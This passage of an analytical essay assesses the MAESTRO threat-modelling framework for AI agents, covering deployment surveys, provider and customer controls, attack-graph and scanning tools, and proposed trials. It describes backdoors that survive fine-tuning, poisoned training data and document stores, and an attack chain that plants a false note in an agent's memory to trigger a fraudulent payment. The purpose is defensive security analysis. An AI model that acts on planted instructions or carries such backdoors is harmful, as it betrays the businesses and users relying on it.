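Most of these agents were simple. In 16 of the 20 cases, people had laid out the workflow in advance. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and about 8% mainly served other software. Threats that arise when many independent agents interact, a major focus of MAESTRO, may therefore matter less to a typical company than ordinary access control. But the study ended in November 2025 and relied partly on the researchers' professional networks, so it may not represent current agents well.

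The findings support MAESTRO's emphasis on data, since 69% of the agents retrieved confidential information. They also suggest that many controls are practical. Interviewed teams gave agents read-only access, tested changes in sandboxes, hid production systems behind restricted interfaces and matched an agent's permissions to its user's. But the teams put the quality of the agent's work ahead of security, and mostly relied on these design choices instead of a systematic security programme.

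A company that buys a finished agent may struggle to find out which controls the agent has. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for public information on 30 widely used agents and found none for 135 of 240 safety entries. The gaps were largest for agents that automate business processes, where 66% of entries were empty. Only four of the 30 agents had safety documents about the agent itself and not just the underlying model, and 23 had no public information about outside testing. Developers may have done work that they didn't publish, but buyers can't use it in a threat model.

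### Who is responsible for a rented model?

Seventeen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used closed models, and 14 did no further training on their models. Nearly all the agents in the Index relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. For most organisations, therefore, the foundation model, which is MAESTRO's first layer, belongs to another company.

MAESTRO's creator acknowledged this in March 2025. Huang (2025), in *Threat Modeling OpenAI's Responses API with the MAESTRO Framework*, divides many of the controls between OpenAI and the developers who build agents with its models, and calls poisoned training data "largely outside the user's control". The table adapts that division:

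| Threat | What the model provider can do | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Check the data and track its provenance | Watch for bias; fine-tune on trusted data |
| Backdoor | Audit the model and its training | Test it with varied and unusual inputs |
| Poisoned document store | Protect any storage it hosts | Restrict access, verify checksums or signatures, keep old versions |
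| Misuse of a tool | Limit the tools it supplies | Check every value before the tool runs; require approval for risky actions |
| Attack on the provider's servers | Secure them | Prepare for an outage |

Huang describes the analysis as a theoretical exercise, but it improves on the original framework by covering the provenance of both training data and retrieved documents. The customer has strong controls over documents and tools but weak controls over the model. The poisoning experiments showed that backdoors can survive fine-tuning on clean data and go undetected in ordinary tests.

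Many agents involve a third company. For example, businesses use HubSpot's Breeze to build agents that run on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues explain that HubSpot can't foresee every way a business will use its agent, and the business can't inspect the model. A table with one owner per row doesn't show this arrangement, so the business should record both the supplier responsible for a control and the employee who deals with that supplier.

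Defenders of layered planning can reply that a company doesn't need to inspect a model to manage the risk, because it can use a contract. Pan and colleagues found that teams already did this for privacy. One team that handled medical records relied on a contract that stopped the model's provider from training on them. The purchasing company could ask its own provider to:

- keep records of the data that went into each version of the model
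- report any poisoned data it finds within a fixed time
- give notice before changing the model, and keep the old version available for a while

Such terms would make the first layer easier to manage. But the contracts in the study protected the customer's data and didn't cover where the provider's data came from. A small manufacturer also has little bargaining power with a leading AI company.

One advantage of depending on a few models is that evaluators can concentrate on them. An independent audit of one popular model's training records could help thousands of customers. That seems a better use of effort than having each customer note in its own threat model that it should ask the developer.

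### One component in several layers

*Beyond the Mandate* lists 11 parts of an AP2 system that an attacker could target and assigns each to at least two MAESTRO layers. The shopping agent belongs to six of the seven layers, so telling only the owner of Layer 3 to protect the agent would leave much of the work unassigned.

People can also disagree about which layer a threat belongs to. Zambare and colleagues list their ten threats in two tables, which give four of the threats different main layers. One table puts supply-chain compromise under security and compliance and the other puts it under data operations, and those layers have different owners at the purchasing company. MAESTRO's creator is also inconsistent. In a February 2026 article, Leath and Huang describe Layer 4 as deployment infrastructure in one passage and as the agent's interaction with tools in another.

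Clear rules can settle some disputes about which layer a threat belongs to. *Beyond the Mandate* assigns each threat to a single layer according to what the attacker changes, even when the affected component spans several. A company could do the same and then name an owner for each threat, using the layers only as a checklist.

Defenders can also point out that MAESTRO tells teams to look for attacks that cross layers. Software can help with this. Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, adapted an existing tool that builds attack graphs, which show how an attacker could combine several weaknesses. An analyst describes the agents, their connections and their known vulnerabilities. The tool then applies rules of the form

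L₀ :- L₁, …, Lₙ

which means that L₀ becomes possible when all the conditions L₁ to Lₙ hold. Two simplified rules for the purchasing agent might be:

- *False note saved* :- *intruder controls agent*, *agent can write notes*
- *False payment proposed* :- *false note saved*, *agent takes account numbers from notes*

The tool joins the rules into a path from the intruder to the payment, and nobody has to decide which layer the notes belong to. If the company makes the agent take account numbers only from the supplier register, the second rule no longer applies and the path disappears.

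Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on a trip planner and an automatic email responder. They carried out multi-step attacks and showed that the tool could graph them. This is better evidence that the tool can describe known attacks than that it can predict new ones. It also can't find a path that depends on a connection or vulnerability nobody has entered.

### Agents change faster than documents

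A threat model describes an agent as it was when the model was written, so it can become outdated as the agent changes. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 24 were released or received major new agent features in 2024 or 2025. Google released the first version of AP2 in 2025 and added support for purchases without the user present in April 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance has also expanded MAESTRO from seven layers to ten.

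Some changes are easy to overlook. In the camera scenario, a new prompt weakened the agent's spending check while the rest of its software stayed the same. Pan and colleagues found that a newer model could break an agent's workflow, so one team kept old models running alongside new ones. An upgrade could also change how an agent responds to a planted instruction.

Leath and Huang describe TITO, a tool that automates the work by reading an agent's code, looking for threats and assigning them to MAESTRO layers. They scanned an example agent that could run commands, handle files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. In about three seconds, TITO found 24 assets, 169 data flows between them and nine threats. It linked several of the threats into one possible attack, in which a user's message could influence the model, cause it to run a command and leave instructions in its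 memory.

TITO can run whenever a developer proposes a change to the code, and block the change if it adds a critical threat. It can also report only the threats that the change introduces. This matters because Leath and Huang found critical threats in every agent with access to tools, so blocking every agent that had one would prevent the release of any agent with tools. TITO made 204 recommendations for one moderately complex agent, so a team would still have to choose which to follow.

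The tool covers only the first three layers, because the others require information from running systems. It also starts only when someone changes the code. The purchasing company's provider could update the rented model, or a supplier could send a forged price list, without any code changing, so the company would need to start a new review after those events as well.

*Beyond the Mandate* gives a better idea of how much automation can find. Its scanner combines a fixed check of the code, a language model that compares the different parts of the system, and simulated attacks. In tests across four of the five AP2 deployments, the three methods together found 14 of 18 threats, while the code check alone found 10. The missed threats included one that the researchers had rated as high severity, poisoned context in a system with several agents. They tested the scanner only on their own system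 and say that testing it on public deployments would give a more realistic picture of its errors.

Automated tools can keep a threat model more up to date than an annual meeting would, but they can't yet replace people who know the business.

### Do framework users have fewer incidents?

Leath and Huang, who created the tool and the framework, say that teams that adopt TITO consistently report a measurable change in behaviour, such as adding more checks between an agent's layers. Leath and Huang give no measurements. Even if developers add more checks, this doesn't show that fewer attacks succeed.

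No published study seems to have compared incidents at organisations that use MAESTRO with incidents at those that don't. The same gap exists for older methods. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) describes research on STRIDE that measured productivity, precision (the share of reported threats that are correct) and recall (the share of correct threats that people report). *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) mentions, in its review of earlier work, interviews at four organisations. Practitioners there agreed that threat analysis makes products more secure, which is some evidence of a benefit but not a count of incidents.

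*Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) counted incidents at 15 organisations in five sectors before and after they introduced controls from a general security framework. The organisations had fewer incidents afterwards and most handled them faster, although one finance company's response time hardly changed. The study wasn't about AI agents or MAESTRO. A before-and-after comparison can also mislead, because a company may adopt a framework after an unusually bad year and then improve by chance.

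The Index found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents, but it doesn't fill the gap because it doesn't record which developers used a layered threat model. Researchers probably also examine popular products more closely.

A fair study would recruit companies that run agents with access to money or confidential data, and randomly assign half to use MAESTRO for a year and half to use STRIDE. Both groups would have the same staff hours and outside help, so that extra attention to security couldn't explain any difference in results. Investigators who didn't know which method a company had used would confirm each incident and record the loss, the number of systems affected and the time to recover.

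With one agent per company, each group would need about 235 companies if MAESTRO cut the average from 0.2 incidents a year to 0.1, and about 940 if it cut the average from 0.05 to 0.025. These estimates use the same kind of calculation as those for the proposed npm trial.

Incident counts can also mislead because MAESTRO encourages better monitoring, so its users might detect attacks that other companies never notice. They could then report more incidents even if they suffered fewer attacks.

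Simulated attacks would avoid this problem and need fewer companies. An outside team could attempt the same ten attacks on every company's agent, including a forged document, a false memory and a compromised supplier account. If 40% succeeded in the STRIDE group and 25% in the MAESTRO group, about 150 independent attempts per group would be enough to detect the difference. Attempts against the same company aren't independent, because one weak control could allow several to succeed. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between them, the number of attempts needed would rise by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to about 420 per group, or 42 companies.

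The same study could test the other conditions with little extra work. Before the attacks, two employees at each company would separately assign the same list of threats to owners, to see whether they agreed. The researchers would then check how many of the planned controls were working. If MAESTRO made no difference to the attacks, these results would help show whether the company had missed the threats, failed to assign them or chosen controls that it couldn't put in place.
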